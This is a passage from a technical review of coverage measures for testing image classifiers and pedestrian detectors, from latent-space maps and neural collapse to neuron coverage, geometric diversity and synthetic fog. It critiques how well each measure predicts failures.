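In the 16-dimensional maps, Bonnasse-Gahot found that distance to the nearest training image generally predicted errors better than whether an image was inside the hull. Networks tended to misclassify images that were inside the hull but far from any training image, and to correctly classify images that were just outside the hull but close to one. This supports the approach of Asudeh and colleagues, who count a location as covered if enough examples lie within a certain radius. But Bonnasse-Gahot measured distance to training images, which doesn't show where a model has been tested, only where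 it has had a chance to learn.

High dimension is also a problem for EASA's suggestion to plot the data in two or three dimensions and look for empty spaces, because a plot can look well filled when the original space is not. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight common methods for making such plots to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Every corner lies outside the convex hull of the others, but many appear in the middle of the plots.

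### What the learned map leaves out

Developers usually train the VAE on the same data as the model under test, so any gap in those data can become a gap in the map. If a pedestrian detector's training images include no fog, nothing in its training would lead the VAE to learn a dimension for fog. The map then has no empty region to show testers that fog is missing, and a test set without fog can get as high a coverage score as one with it.

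In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, Ord (2024) calls the task that the detector would face in fog "hyperpolation". If all the examples lie on a line in a larger space, extrapolation means estimating a value beyond the ends of the line, while hyperpolation means estimating a value off the line. Ord shows that a good guess is sometimes possible, especially if a simple pattern in the larger space would explain the data on the line. But infinitely many patterns fit the same examples, and the examples alone don't determine which is right. Testers therefore can't use a map built only from clear days to determine how the detector will behave in fog.

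Adding foggy images to the test set may not solve the problem, because the first step's filter may discard them as unrealistic. Dola and colleagues found that their filter rejected the vast majority of digit and clothing images whose brightness had been changed, although it accepted enough of the altered CIFAR-10 images for the experiment to include them. A change in brightness might be unrealistic for a scanned digit, but it occurs every evening in images from a street camera. Testers who use such a filter should look at what it rejects, since those images may be the novelties that EASA worries about.

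Even if the training data include some fog, the third step could drop the dimension that represents it. About 0.18% of the images in BDD100K are foggy. Suppose the VAE uses one dimension only for fog, and the penalty on that dimension is 3.8 for each foggy image, as calculated earlier, and zero for the others. The average penalty is then about 0.007, below the threshold of 0.01, so the testers would drop the dimension as carrying no information. Dola and colleagues chose that threshold for other data sets and advise testers to check it for each new one.

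Equally likely intervals also tend to hide rare conditions, as wide bins for visibility do. With 20 intervals, the outermost one contains 5% of the images. If a dimension measured the density of fog, one image of light fog in that interval could count as covering the thickest 0.1% as well. Dola and colleagues propose measuring coverage separately in thin outer shells of the map, where rare inputs should lie, but they leave this to future work.

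Small objects can also disappear. To save time, the researchers reduced the ImageNet photographs to 32 by 32 pixels before training the VAE, while the classifiers they tested received 224 by 224 pixel images. A pedestrian 40 pixels tall in the larger image would be about six pixels tall in the smaller one. The map could still separate a bright street from a dark one, but probably not a pedestrian with a pushchair from one without.

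A learned map has practical advantages over features taken from the tested network. Byun and colleagues point out that developers retrain their models constantly, which can change any score based on a model's internal structure. A separate VAE gives the same test set the same score for every version of the detector. Developers can also train the VAE on a broader collection than the detector's training data, with streets from more cities and seasons, so that the two are less likely to share gaps. Testers still need a list of named attributes for conditions missing from the broader collection, because a list can include fog before anyone has collected a foggy image.

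## Coverage in the tested network's own features

An image that is easy for one model can be hard for another, and a separately trained feature extractor can't show the difference. Testers can instead measure coverage in the features that the tested model uses to compute its answers.

### How a classifier places an image

A typical image classifier has two stages. Many layers turn the image into a list of features, h, and a final layer uses these to give each class i a score:

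score of class i = aᵢ · h + bᵢ

The network learns the weights aᵢ and the constant bᵢ in training. It picks the class with the highest score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The largest probability is its confidence. With two classes, a tie gives a confidence of 50%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The decision boundary between two classes is where they tie for the highest score.

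Developers often continue training after the network classifies every training image correctly, because higher confidence still reduces the loss. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) studied this last phase for three types of network and seven image collections. A class's centre is the average of the features of all its training images. As training continued, the features of each class's images gathered more tightly around their centre, and the centres moved until they were all equally far apart. The networks came to assign images to the class with the nearest centre. Papyan and colleagues call these changes "neural collapse".

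Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that test images bunched together much less than training images. The test images bunched more tightly when the training set grew from 12,500 images to 50,000. How spread out the same test images are can therefore depend on how much data the network was trained on.

Measured coverage also depends on the choice of layer. In a small preliminary experiment, Hui and colleagues found that features collapsed first and most in the last layer, and least in the first. A test set that looks bunched in the last layer may therefore look varied in an earlier one.

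### Four measures of a test set

Mani and colleagues proposed four measures based on this picture. The first is the balance between classes. If nᵢ of the n test images belong to class i, and there are C classes, then

balance of class i = nᵢ × C / n

The ideal is 1 for every class. If 500 of 10,000 digits are 7s, the balance for that class is 0.5. The second and third measures are shares of the images in each class:

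centre share = images of class i within a distance r of its centre / nᵢ

boundary share = images of class i with confidence between θ₁ and θ₂ / nᵢ

The fourth is the boundary share for each pair of classes, such as 3s and 9s. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and 10,000 test images, so each pair would average only about two images even if every image lay near a boundary.

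Mani and colleagues want test images to be well spread, but they also write that the centre share should ideally "tend towards 0". A test set that achieved this would have no typical images, even though these make up most of the inputs an accurate model receives in use.

Confidence is an imperfect guide to how close an image is to a boundary. A confidence of 50% could mean that a second class has 49%, or that nine other classes have less than 6% each. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the margin, the difference between the two highest probabilities. The margin is 1 percentage point in the first case and 44 in the second.

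Neither the centre share nor the boundary share can identify an image that the network misclassifies with high confidence. Suppose a classifier mistakes a pedestrian in fog for empty road. The image's features may then lie near the centre of the "no pedestrian" class and far from the centre of its true class, and the classifier's confidence may be too high for the image to count as a boundary case.

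As with chest X-rays, the network's features may lose distinctions that matter to testers. Hui and colleagues imagine a network trained only to separate animals from objects. If its features collapsed completely, every animal would map to the same point, and a test set without frogs would look the same in feature space as one with them. Real networks don't collapse this completely on test images.

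### The experiment on five image collections

In 2019, Mani and colleagues applied their measures to five standard test sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers from street photographs), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each, they trained three networks: LeNet, an early five-layer design, and the deeper VGG-19 and ResNet-20.

They began with a standard check for differences between training and test data. For each class, they fitted one mixture of ten bell-shaped distributions to the training images and another to the test images. They compared the two using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each mixture from their average. Unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, it stays finite when one distribution is zero somewhere. The test sets were mostly close to the training data. In MNIST, only the 2s, 7s and 8s diverged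 much, and in CIFAR-10 and SVHN the training and test distributions overlapped almost completely in every class.

All the test sets were balanced between classes except SVHN, which had more of some digits than others. That isn't necessarily a fault, since some digits may be more common in real house numbers.

The centre shares were less reassuring. VGG-19 and ResNet-20 placed most of the MNIST and SVHN test images near the class centres, while LeNet, usually the least accurate of the three, spread them more widely. Mani and colleagues suggest that the more accurate networks may therefore not have been thoroughly tested.

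To test them further, the researchers generated new points. They altered the features of images near the boundaries, keeping the results either close to a boundary or close to a class centre, and used a decoder network to turn features into images. No person labelled the points. The correct answers came from rules about how the network's output should change as a point moves towards or away from a centre. For each network and collection, the researchers made 20 test sets, with four sizes and five mixtures of the two kinds of point. Size made little difference to accuracy, which was roughly as follows:

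| Collection | Network | Standard test set | Boundary points only | Half of each | Points near centres only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 99.5% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| | ResNet-20 | 99.6% | 10% | 55% | 100% |
| | VGG-19 | 99.6% | 10% | 27% | 44% |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet | 88.5% | 10% | 48% | 86% |
| | ResNet-20 | 92.6% | 10% | 53% | 95% |
| | VGG-19 | 93.1% | 10% | 36% | 62% |
| SVHN | LeNet | 89.5% | 10% | 18% | 27% |
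| | ResNet-20 | 96.4% | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| | VGG-19 | 96.8% | 10% | 30% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 70.7% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| | ResNet-20 | 92.4% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| | VGG-19 | 91.0% | 10% | 12% | 14% |

On CIFAR-100, no network scored more than 8% on any mixture. Mani and colleagues conclude that the standard test sets aren't good enough. They also consider LeNet more robust than VGG-19 because it scored higher on the generated digits and clothes.

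### What the generated points measured

These conclusions are too strong, because the scores probably say more about how the researchers made the points than about the networks.

Every network scored about 10% on the boundary points, the same as random guessing among ten classes. On CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%, the scores were between 0 and 1.7%. If a point lay between two classes and its label was one of them, a network that predicted one or the other should be right about half the time. A score of 10% suggests that the networks' predictions were unrelated to the labels.

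The generated points near the class centres are no more convincing. VGG-19 placed most of the real MNIST test images near those centres. If it had classified only 44% of those images correctly, its accuracy on the whole test set could have been at most 72%, even if it got every other image right. Its actual accuracy was 99.6%, so the generated points near the centres can't be like the real images there.

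For CIFAR-10, the mixture hardly affected the scores. A fault in the generated points would explain this better than the poor quality of the thumbnail images, which Mani and colleagues blame. SVHN's images are the same size, MNIST's are smaller, and ResNet-20 correctly classified 92% of the original CIFAR-10 images.

Mani and colleagues acknowledge that altered features may not match any valid image, and that the images they decoded near boundaries were low quality. Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, also object that decoders of this kind often produce only noise. Another weakness is that the comparison between LeNet and VGG-19 used a different test for each network, because each network's points came from its own features.

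The researchers set the thresholds r, θ₁ and θ₂ by hand and warn that different values might change the results, but they don't report the values they used.

Newer generators make clearer images, but the problem of labels remains. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents Mimicry, a tool that blends features of two classes until the tested network assigns the two classes almost equal probability. About 20 people viewed ten of its images per collection. For MNIST, they recognised some digit 96.5% of the time, but they saw the original digit only 46% of the time and the digit blended into it 42%. When people are that divided, there is no correct answer to mark the network against. For ImageNet photographs, they saw either of the two intended classes only 25% of the time.

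### Why accurate networks have few boundary cases

Accurate networks place few real test images near a boundary. This finding doesn't depend on generated points, but it isn't evidence of a bad test set, because an accurate network should have few boundary cases in any random sample.

Suppose boundary cases are images with a confidence between 50% and 70%, and the network's confidence is accurate, so that it is right on 70% of the images where its confidence is 70%. The network then gets at least 30% of its boundary cases wrong. VGG-19 made 39 errors on the 10,000 MNIST test images, so at most 39 / 0.3 = 130 of them, or 1.3%, could be boundary cases. LeNet made 2,933 errors on CIFAR-10, so by the same calculation almost the whole test set could be boundary cases. Hui and colleagues similarly say that the spread of test images has to shrink as a model's test error falls.

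Mani and colleagues hypothesise that a network's accuracy is more trustworthy if the test images are spread out in its feature space. This is wrong for average performance on a random sample. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound whether or not the images are spread out, and chance variation is smaller for the more accurate network, at about 0.1 percentage points either way for VGG-19 on MNIST compared with 0.9 for LeNet on CIFAR-10.

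Their concern still holds in a narrower form, because few tests cover the inputs about which an accurate network is least certain. If 130 boundary cases were spread evenly over the 45 pairs of digits, each pair would have about three. This matters if such inputs become more common in use. If a worse camera made 20% of images boundary cases, and the network got between 30% and 50% of them wrong, they would add 6 to 10 percentage points to the failure rate. Testers would have little data for narrowing that range.

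### Testing uncertain inputs on purpose

Testers can use the network's own confidence to find uncertain inputs without labels. In the comparison by Byun and colleagues, choosing the least certain images revealed more failures than any coverage measure did. But a test set chosen this way gives a biased estimate of the average loss. *Active Testing* (2021) warns that the estimate will probably be too high, because the least certain inputs tend to be harder than average.

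Reweighting the results corrects for this. Suppose 1% of a large pool of images are boundary cases, and testers label 500 of these and 500 others. If the network fails on 200 of the boundary cases and none of the others, its raw failure rate is 20%. Weighting each group by its share of the pool gives 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 0%, or 0.4%. A random sample of 1,000 would have included only about ten boundary cases.

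This approach gives less information about confident images than a random sample does. If none of 500 confident images fail, the upper limit on their failure rate is 0.6%, compared with 0.3% if none of the 990 in a random sample fail. The approach is most likely to miss confident errors.

*Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) describes DeepEST, a method that uses the failures found so far to choose which inputs to test next, then corrects its accuracy estimate for the uneven selection. *DeepSample* (2024) compares eight sampling methods that aim to estimate accuracy reliably and expose errors with a small test set.

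Other researchers have looked for better signs of error than confidence. Liu and colleagues' method compares a network's final predictions with those of up to 30 versions saved during training. It prioritises images for labelling if their predictions vary a lot or their final margin is small. The method scored 1.5% to 16.6% higher than its rivals at finding failures early. It would still rank an image near the bottom if every saved version confidently made the same mistake.

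### Latent Space Class Dispersion

In 2025, Vekariya and colleagues proposed a measure without thresholds. Latent Space Class Dispersion (LSCD) is the average distance between test images and the centres of their true classes:

LSCD of class i = sum of the distances of its images from the class centre / number of its images

LSCD = average of these values over all classes

The centres come from the training images, and the features are the class scores, so a ten-class network has ten features. If the test set's LSCD is close to the training set's, the test images are about as typical as the training images. Vekariya and colleagues take a higher value to mean that the test set tests parts of the feature space that ordinary images do not reach.

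They measured LSCD for networks trained on MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They also made "corner cases" by applying changes such as fog, rain and blur to images that the networks had classified correctly, and keeping the altered images that they got wrong:

| Collection | Accuracy on test set | LSCD, training set | LSCD, test set | LSCD, corner cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
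| MNIST | 98.60% | 25.10 | 25.27 | 57–58 |
| SVHN | 92.83% | 6.08 | 6.14 | 11 |
| GTSRB | 99.71% | not given | 55.71 | 187–189 |

The rise for corner cases is almost inevitable, because the researchers selected images whose true class didn't get the highest score, and LSCD measures distance from the centre of the true class in the space of those same scores. An automatic checker accepted 99.56% of the corner cases as valid, but its lenient threshold was designed to reject only one in 10,000 ordinary images.

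The main evaluation used deliberately altered models. Vekariya and colleagues retrained the networks with 15 types of fault, such as wrong labels, missing training images or an unsuitable learning rate, which gave 129 altered models. For each one, they calculated a mutation score:

mutation score = test images on which the altered and original models disagree / all test images

A high score is supposed to show that a test set is good at exposing faults, but calculating it requires training many models. The researchers wanted a cheaper substitute. They compared LSCD with distance-based surprise coverage, an older measure based on each image's distance from its nearest training examples. The average correlations with the mutation score were:

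| Measure | Correlation with mutation score |
|---|---|
| Surprise coverage | 0.251 |
| LSCD | 0.874 |
| Accuracy | −0.954 |

LSCD is a much better substitute for the mutation score than surprise coverage is. It is also about 36 times faster to calculate, taking under three minutes for all 129 models, because it compares each image with one class centre instead of many training images. But plain accuracy tracks the mutation score even more closely, and LSCD doesn't save any labelling, since it needs the true class of every image.

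On the standard test sets, accuracy correlates strongly with mutation score largely because of how the two are defined. If the original model is right about an image, an altered model disagrees with it exactly when the altered model is wrong. The original traffic-sign model is right on 99.71% of test images, so an altered model's mutation score on the test set can differ from its error rate by at most 0.29 points.

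The correlations also compare altered models rather than test sets. They show that badly damaged models tend to place images further from the class centres, but not that a test set with a higher LSCD would expose more faults.

LSCD has no fixed scale, which makes it hard to compare between networks. If a developer doubled every weight and constant in the final layer, the network would give the same answers, but its LSCD would double. The gap between training and test values also depends on how long training lasts. Hui and colleagues found that long training can bunch the training images tightly while the test images remain spread out. The test set would then look more demanding even though it had not changed.

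Measures based on a network's own features are still used. In *ADEPT*, Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) present a tool that runs surprise coverage, boundary coverage and several other measures through one interface. They built it because the existing programs were hard to install and compare, and some measures had no public code.

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to language models in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's activations into many features that people can often interpret. For Llama 3.1 8B, 314 of these features, about 1%, were missing from a suite of ten benchmarks, and most of the others had low coverage. Bohacek and colleagues note that the method can reveal gaps only for concepts the autoencoder has learned to represent.

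## Whether higher coverage finds more failures

Suppose two teams each test the same pedestrian detector on 1,000 labelled images, and one team's test set has higher coverage. If the coverage score is useful as evidence, the higher-coverage set should usually expose more distinct failures or give a failure rate closer to the rate in operation.

This comparison requires test sets of the same size, because larger ones tend to have higher coverage and reveal more failures anyway. Dola and colleagues reported a near-perfect correlation for Input Distribution Coverage, but their test sets grew at every step, so the result doesn't meet this requirement.

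The failures also need to be distinct, because many can share one cause. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 40 consecutive frames, the testers have 40 failures but have found only one problem. They would learn more from five misses in five different situations.

Even then, coverage differs from the ability to reveal failures, as Kim and colleagues point out. A test set of only difficult images could reveal many failures but leave ordinary driving untested.

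### Measures based on activations

In 2017, the developers of a testing tool called DeepXplore proposed neuron coverage, which counts each unit (neuron) of a network as either active or inactive:

neuron coverage = units whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test image / all units

If a network has four units, and one image activates the first two while another activates the second and third, neuron coverage is 75%.

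A later measure, k-multisection coverage, makes finer distinctions. Testers record the lowest and highest activation of each unit on the training data and divide that range into k equal sections:

k-multisection coverage = sections that at least one test image reaches / (k × number of units)

If k is 5, a unit whose activations ranged from 0 to 10 in training has five sections of width 2. Three images that produce activations of 1, 1.5 and 7 reach two of the five sections, or 40%. Related measures count the units that go outside their training range, or those that are among the most active in their layer for at least one image.

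Surprise coverage compares each image's activations with those of the training images, either by distance or by estimating how likely such activations are. Testers divide the resulting scale into buckets and calculate the share that contain at least one image. Because the scale has only one dimension, a foggy street and a flooded one could fall into the same bucket.

The settings can decide the score. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, ran the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images through a 21-layer network:

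| Measure | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Threshold 0.3 | 99.9% |
| | Threshold 0.6 | 90.2% |
| | Threshold 0.9 | 43.1% |
| k-multisection coverage | k = 10 | 99.6% |
| | k = 1,000 | 82.5% |
| | k = 10,000 | 58.3% |

The last score depends heavily on the size of the test set. Each image reaches at most one section per unit, so even 10,000 images spread uniformly at random over a unit's 10,000 sections would reach only about 63% of them.

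### The analogy with code coverage

DeepXplore modelled neuron coverage on code coverage, the share of a program's statements that its tests run. A test that never runs a statement can't reveal a fault in it, so low code coverage is a clear warning. But a network calculates every unit's activation for every image, and a unit counts as uncovered only because its activation stayed below a chosen threshold. A network's mistakes also arise from many weights acting together, so there is usually no faulty unit for a test to reach.

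*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) identifies two assumptions behind code coverage that do not hold for neural networks. One is that inputs which run the same code all succeed or all fail. A network can classify one image correctly but misclassify a copy with changes too small to see. Hamlet and Taylor doubted that testers could rely on this assumption even for ordinary programs.

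The other assumption is that more varied inputs raise coverage. The variety of test sets had a significant positive correlation with their coverage in only 13 of the 175 configurations tested (combinations of network, coverage measure and test-set size).

### Counting faults instead of failures

Aghababaeyan and colleagues also compared coverage with failures, using equal-sized test sets of ordinary images. Their six trained networks classified handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers or CIFAR-10 photographs.

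To count distinct faults, they first collected the training and test images that each network misclassified. They used a separate network, VGG-16, to extract 512 features from each image. They added the true class and the wrong class the tested network chose, compressed the features into fewer dimensions, and ran an algorithm that finds dense clusters. They treated each cluster as one fault and discarded images that fitted no cluster. One digit classifier made 9,270 errors, which formed 85 clusters. The other networks had between 137 and 187 clusters.

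If the images in a cluster share a cause, training on some of them should correct the others. The researchers tested this on the ten largest clusters for each of two networks. They added 85% of a cluster to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining 15%. The retrained networks got 67% and 69% of those images right on average, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. The clusters therefore separate the faults to some extent, but not cleanly. Part of the gain may come just from showing the network more images of the right class, since the clustering used class labels.

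For each network, the researchers then drew 60 random test sets of each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. Within each size, they checked whether the test sets with higher coverage contained more faults. Seven coverage measures, six networks and five sizes gave 210 configurations. They also tried geometric diversity, a measure of how much the images in a test set differ from one another:

| Measure | Significant positive correlations with faults, out of 30 |
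|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage (most active units in each layer) | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, by likelihood | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage (units outside their training range) | 2 |
| Strong activation coverage (units above their training range) | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, by distance | 0 |
| Geometric diversity | 30 |

The coverage measures had significant positive correlations with fault detection in 18 of the 210 configurations. Chance alone would produce about five, so coverage may have some relation to faults. But with 60 test sets, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, so any relation the study missed was probably weak. Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

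Their networks were unusually inaccurate. One digit classifier was right on 84.5% of test images and the other on 87.9%, although networks of these types often reach 98% or more. Coverage might relate differently to the errors of more accurate networks.

### How geometric diversity works

Geometric diversity treats the features of each image as an arrow in feature space. The arrows for a test set span a volume, which is larger when they point in different directions. If V is a table with one row of features per image, then

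geometric diversity = det(V × Vᵀ)

which is the square of that volume. For two arrows of length 1, it equals sin²θ, where θ is the angle between them. It is 1 if they are at right angles, 0.25 if they are 30 degrees apart, and 0 if they are identical. The features came from VGG-16 again, so the score didn't depend on the network under test.

The correlation between diversity and faults was positive in every configuration but never strong. For four of the six networks, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.39. Squaring these values shows that the diversity and fault rankings shared only 6% to 15% of their variation. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the share of images a network got wrong. A more diverse test set may therefore contain more kinds of failure, but its diversity does not predict the failure rate.

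The results are also surprisingly uniform. Each correlation is based on only 60 test sets, so chance should give the values a standard deviation of about 0.12, but the 20 published values for those four networks have a standard deviation of less than 0.04. The results for the coverage measures, which came from the same test sets, vary much more. This uniformity is a good reason for an independent replication.

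Test sets that are spread out in VGG-16's feature space might also reach more fault clusters simply because VGG-16 supplied the features for both the diversity score and the clusters. The researchers checked for this by clustering all the test images, including those the tested network got right. Test sets that reached more of these clusters didn't contain significantly more faults in any of eight comparisons. Counting the faults with features from a different network would be a more direct check.

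### Altered images and retraining

Yang, Shi and colleagues asked whether images that raise coverage make better training data. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they repeated and extended an experiment by Yan and colleagues. They used a tool called DeepHunter to rotate, blur, brighten or otherwise alter training images. They kept the altered images that a network misclassified and that raised coverage, added these to the training data in stages, and retrained the network.

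They assessed the retrained networks on 11 measures of quality, all concerned with adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause errors). None of the measures improved steadily as coverage rose, but this is a demanding standard, since a measure can fall at one step and still improve overall. In a more informative comparison, they retrained networks on altered images that caused errors without raising coverage. These networks did not differ significantly on any of the 11 measures from those retrained on images that raised coverage.

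Yang and colleagues also found that DeepHunter caused fewer errors than methods that calculate which small pixel changes would most increase a network's loss. They confirmed the earlier result and extended it to satellite images and a larger network. But neither experiment compares ordinary test sets of equal size. A test set can be good evidence of performance even if retraining on it doesn't help. And a car's camera is unlikely to produce pixel patterns calculated to increase a network's loss.

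Altered images can also make coverage look more useful than it is. A strong alteration may raise coverage by pushing activations into ranges that ordinary images rarely reach, and it may also make the network fail. Coverage and failures then rise together because the alteration raises both. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which coverage was correlated with the number of errors when the test sets included adversarial images, but not when they contained only natural ones.

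This problem affects much of the field. Guo and colleagues reviewed 89 papers published up to April 2025 and found that research on generating tests had focused mainly on adversarial ones. They counted 36 studies of test generation that reported the number of failures found, but only nine that measured how varied those failures were. Some studies of coverage measures remove the effect of test set size by using sets of equal size with different proportions of failing inputs, but if the failing inputs are altered images, the effect of the alteration remains.

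### Neural Coverage and three formal requirements

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage, which has no thresholds or sections to choose. For a single unit, it is the variance of the unit's activations over the test set. For a layer with m units, it also takes into account how the units vary together:

layer score = sum of the absolute values of all variances and covariances / m²

The network's score is the sum over its layers.

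In April 2026, at the software engineering conference ICSE, Kim and colleagues argued that Neural Coverage lacks three properties that any coverage measure should have:

- Adding tests should never lower the score.
- The score should not depend on the order of the tests.
- The score should have a known maximum, so that testers can tell how much remains to be done.

Suppose two images give a unit activations of +10 and −10, so the variance is 100. If the testers add two images with activations of +5 and −5, the variance falls to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4, or 62.5. The larger test set has a lower score even though it contains every image in the smaller one.

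Yuan and colleagues had tried to prevent this by counting new tests only when they raise the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If the ±10 images come first, the score is 100 and the ±5 images don't count. If the ±5 images come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 with the ±10 images. Kim and colleagues measured this effect on real networks by shuffling the same test set 20 times. The gap between the highest and lowest scores ranged from 0.84% to 4.22% for three networks on CIFAR-10, and reached 10.42% for one of the three networks on the larger ImageNet photographs.

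Summing over layers is also a problem because the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case. A test set that barely varies the earlier layers could therefore still score well. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately.

Measures that count regions meet all three requirements automatically, but this doesn't make them useful. A "coverage" score equal to the number of test images divided by 10,000, capped at 100%, would meet them too. Neuron coverage meets them, yet it had almost no relation to faults in the 2021 experiment. Geometric diversity did better there but fails two of the requirements. It has no fixed maximum, and a single duplicate image reduces it to zero, so the researchers had to remove duplicates first. Testers can use it to compare test sets of equal size, but not to decide when they have tested enough.

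Kim and colleagues also question the evidence for Neural Coverage. Yuan and colleagues had ranked test sets by how good they should be, then checked which measures reproduced the ranking. One test set they ranked as weak contained images with small adversarial changes that did not alter the network's answers. When Kim and colleagues made such a test set from CIFAR-10 images, it detected 46 of 101 deliberately damaged networks, slightly more than the 44 detected by the original images, so it was clearly not the weaker set.

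They suggest comparing coverage measures on a sequence of test sets, each containing the one before. This can show how strongly a measure responds to additional tests, but not that coverage predicts failures better than the number of tests does.

### Combination coverage and classification errors

The most direct evidence on combinations of feature values comes from *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (Cody and Freeman, 2023). Cody and Freeman examined whether set-difference coverage, which compares the combinations in two data sets, differs between the examples a model gets right and those it gets wrong. They trained three simple classifiers on each of six public data sets, whose subjects included wine, rice grains and breast cancer.

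Cody and Freeman divided each continuous feature into five bins and split the test examples into correct and incorrect ones. For each group, they calculated the share of the feature-value combinations in the training data that the group lacked. This share differed between the two groups in almost every case, which they take as evidence that coverage can anticipate errors.

The size of the groups may explain much of this difference. The rice data set has 3,810 examples, so a random fifth of it contains 762. A classifier with 92% accuracy gets about 701 of them right and 61 wrong. A group of 61 will lack more combinations than a group of 701 even if the errors are completely random. If the features were independent and the bins equally likely, random groups of these sizes would contain the following shares of all possible combinations:

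| Features per combination | 61 examples | 701 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 39% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 9% | 67% |

Real features of rice grains, such as length and area, are not independent, so the shares would differ. But two of the study's results fit this explanation. The difference between the groups tended to grow with the classifier's accuracy, and higher accuracy also makes the groups more unequal in size. There was hardly any difference in only one case, a classifier with 48% accuracy on the yeast data, where the two groups were almost equally large. Cody and Freeman describe no step to equalise the group sizes. Comparing the errors with an equally large random sample of correct answers would show how much of the difference remains.

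They also found that the results depended more on the data set than on the classifier or the number of features per combination. To reduce this dependence, they used metric learning, which transforms the features so that examples from different classes lie further apart. Across 18 cases (six data sets, each with combinations of two, three and four features), the transformed features gave a larger difference between the groups in ten cases, the same difference in five and a smaller one in the three rice cases.

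These counts are biased towards metric learning, because Cody and Freeman tried three methods and reported the best one in each case. The methods also learned from all the data, including the labels of the test examples. Testers who want to anticipate errors on new inputs don't have those labels.

As with the rotated digits, combination coverage can track errors only if its features separate the inputs a model is more likely to get wrong from the rest. Features that do this for the wine data may not do it for the rice data.

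### Which measures have better evidence

For the older activation measures, the evidence from ordinary images is mostly against the idea that higher coverage finds more failures. The studies from 2021 and 2022 used small image classifiers, and they don't show whether the same is true for larger networks or for the roughly twenty activation measures from 2023 onwards that Guo and colleagues list in their survey. But they also found no agreement on how to evaluate coverage measures, so good results for a new measure may reflect the choice of test sets.

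The evidence is somewhat better for coverage measured on features from outside the tested network. Geometric diversity was weakly but consistently related to the number of distinct faults. Byun and colleagues used a learned map to select tests, and the results were mixed when the number of tests was held equal.

There is little direct evidence that coverage of named conditions predicts failures, but its value doesn't depend on such evidence in the way that the value of activation coverage does. A safety argument may include the claim that a detector works in fog, and a test set without fog can't support that claim, whether or not coverage correlates with failures. No safety argument includes a claim about one unit's activation lying between 0.4 and 0.5, so a gap in that range matters only if such gaps are associated with failures.

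Few studies examine whether coverage helps a test set predict performance. Guo and colleagues list two that used coverage to help choose a smaller test set, then measured how closely a model's accuracy on it matched its accuracy on the full set. Even a perfect match would not show how well the model performs in operation, where the data may differ from the full test set.

Developers with a large labelled pool can check a coverage measure on their own detector by drawing 60 random test sets of 500 images each, keeping frames from the same drive together, and calculating each set's coverage. They then group the detector's misses by apparent cause and see whether the test sets with higher coverage contain more of the groups. People who haven't seen the coverage scores should do the grouping, without using the features used to measure coverage.

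## Adding tests where coverage is thin

Testers who find an empty region can record real examples of it, build the scene in a simulator, edit images they already have, or generate new ones from a latent space. The cheaper methods make it harder to know whether an image resembles real operation and what the correct answer is. All four methods change the mix of examples in the test set, so its raw score no longer estimates average performance.

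### Costs and doubts

Suppose the testers want 299 real images of fog at dusk, enough to support a failure rate below 1% if the detector passes them all. They have to wait for the weather, drive in it, and label every pedestrian by hand. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) calls the lack of large foggy data sets the main bottleneck in developing vehicle perception for fog. Real images raise little doubt about realism, but their labels are less certain than usual because the fog may also hide pedestrians from the people labeling them. If all 299 images come from a few evenings on one road, they count as far fewer independent tests.

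A simulator places every pedestrian itself, so the labels are exact and cost nothing extra. But convincing streets are expensive to build, and a detector may respond differently to rendered people and fog than to real ones. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, warn that behaviour in synthetic conditions does not necessarily predict behaviour in real ones.

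Editing existing images is cheaper and usually preserves the labels. Li and colleagues turned a clear street scene into 103 images: the original, ten with one kind of weather, 36 with two and 56 with three. Only the weather differs, so testers can attribute any change in a detector's output to the edit. But all 103 images show the same street and road users, so the edits don't add coverage of other scenes.

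Good artificial fog depends on distance. A common physical model calculates each pixel as

brightness in fog = e^(−βd) × original brightness + (1 − e^(−βd)) × brightness of the fog

where d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. Visibility is roughly 3/β, the distance at which only 5% of an object's contrast remains. If the visibility is 100 metres, a pedestrian 20 metres away keeps 55% of their contrast, and one 200 metres away keeps 0.25%. The original label still records the distant pedestrian, whom no camera could see, so testers have to decide whether to count the miss.

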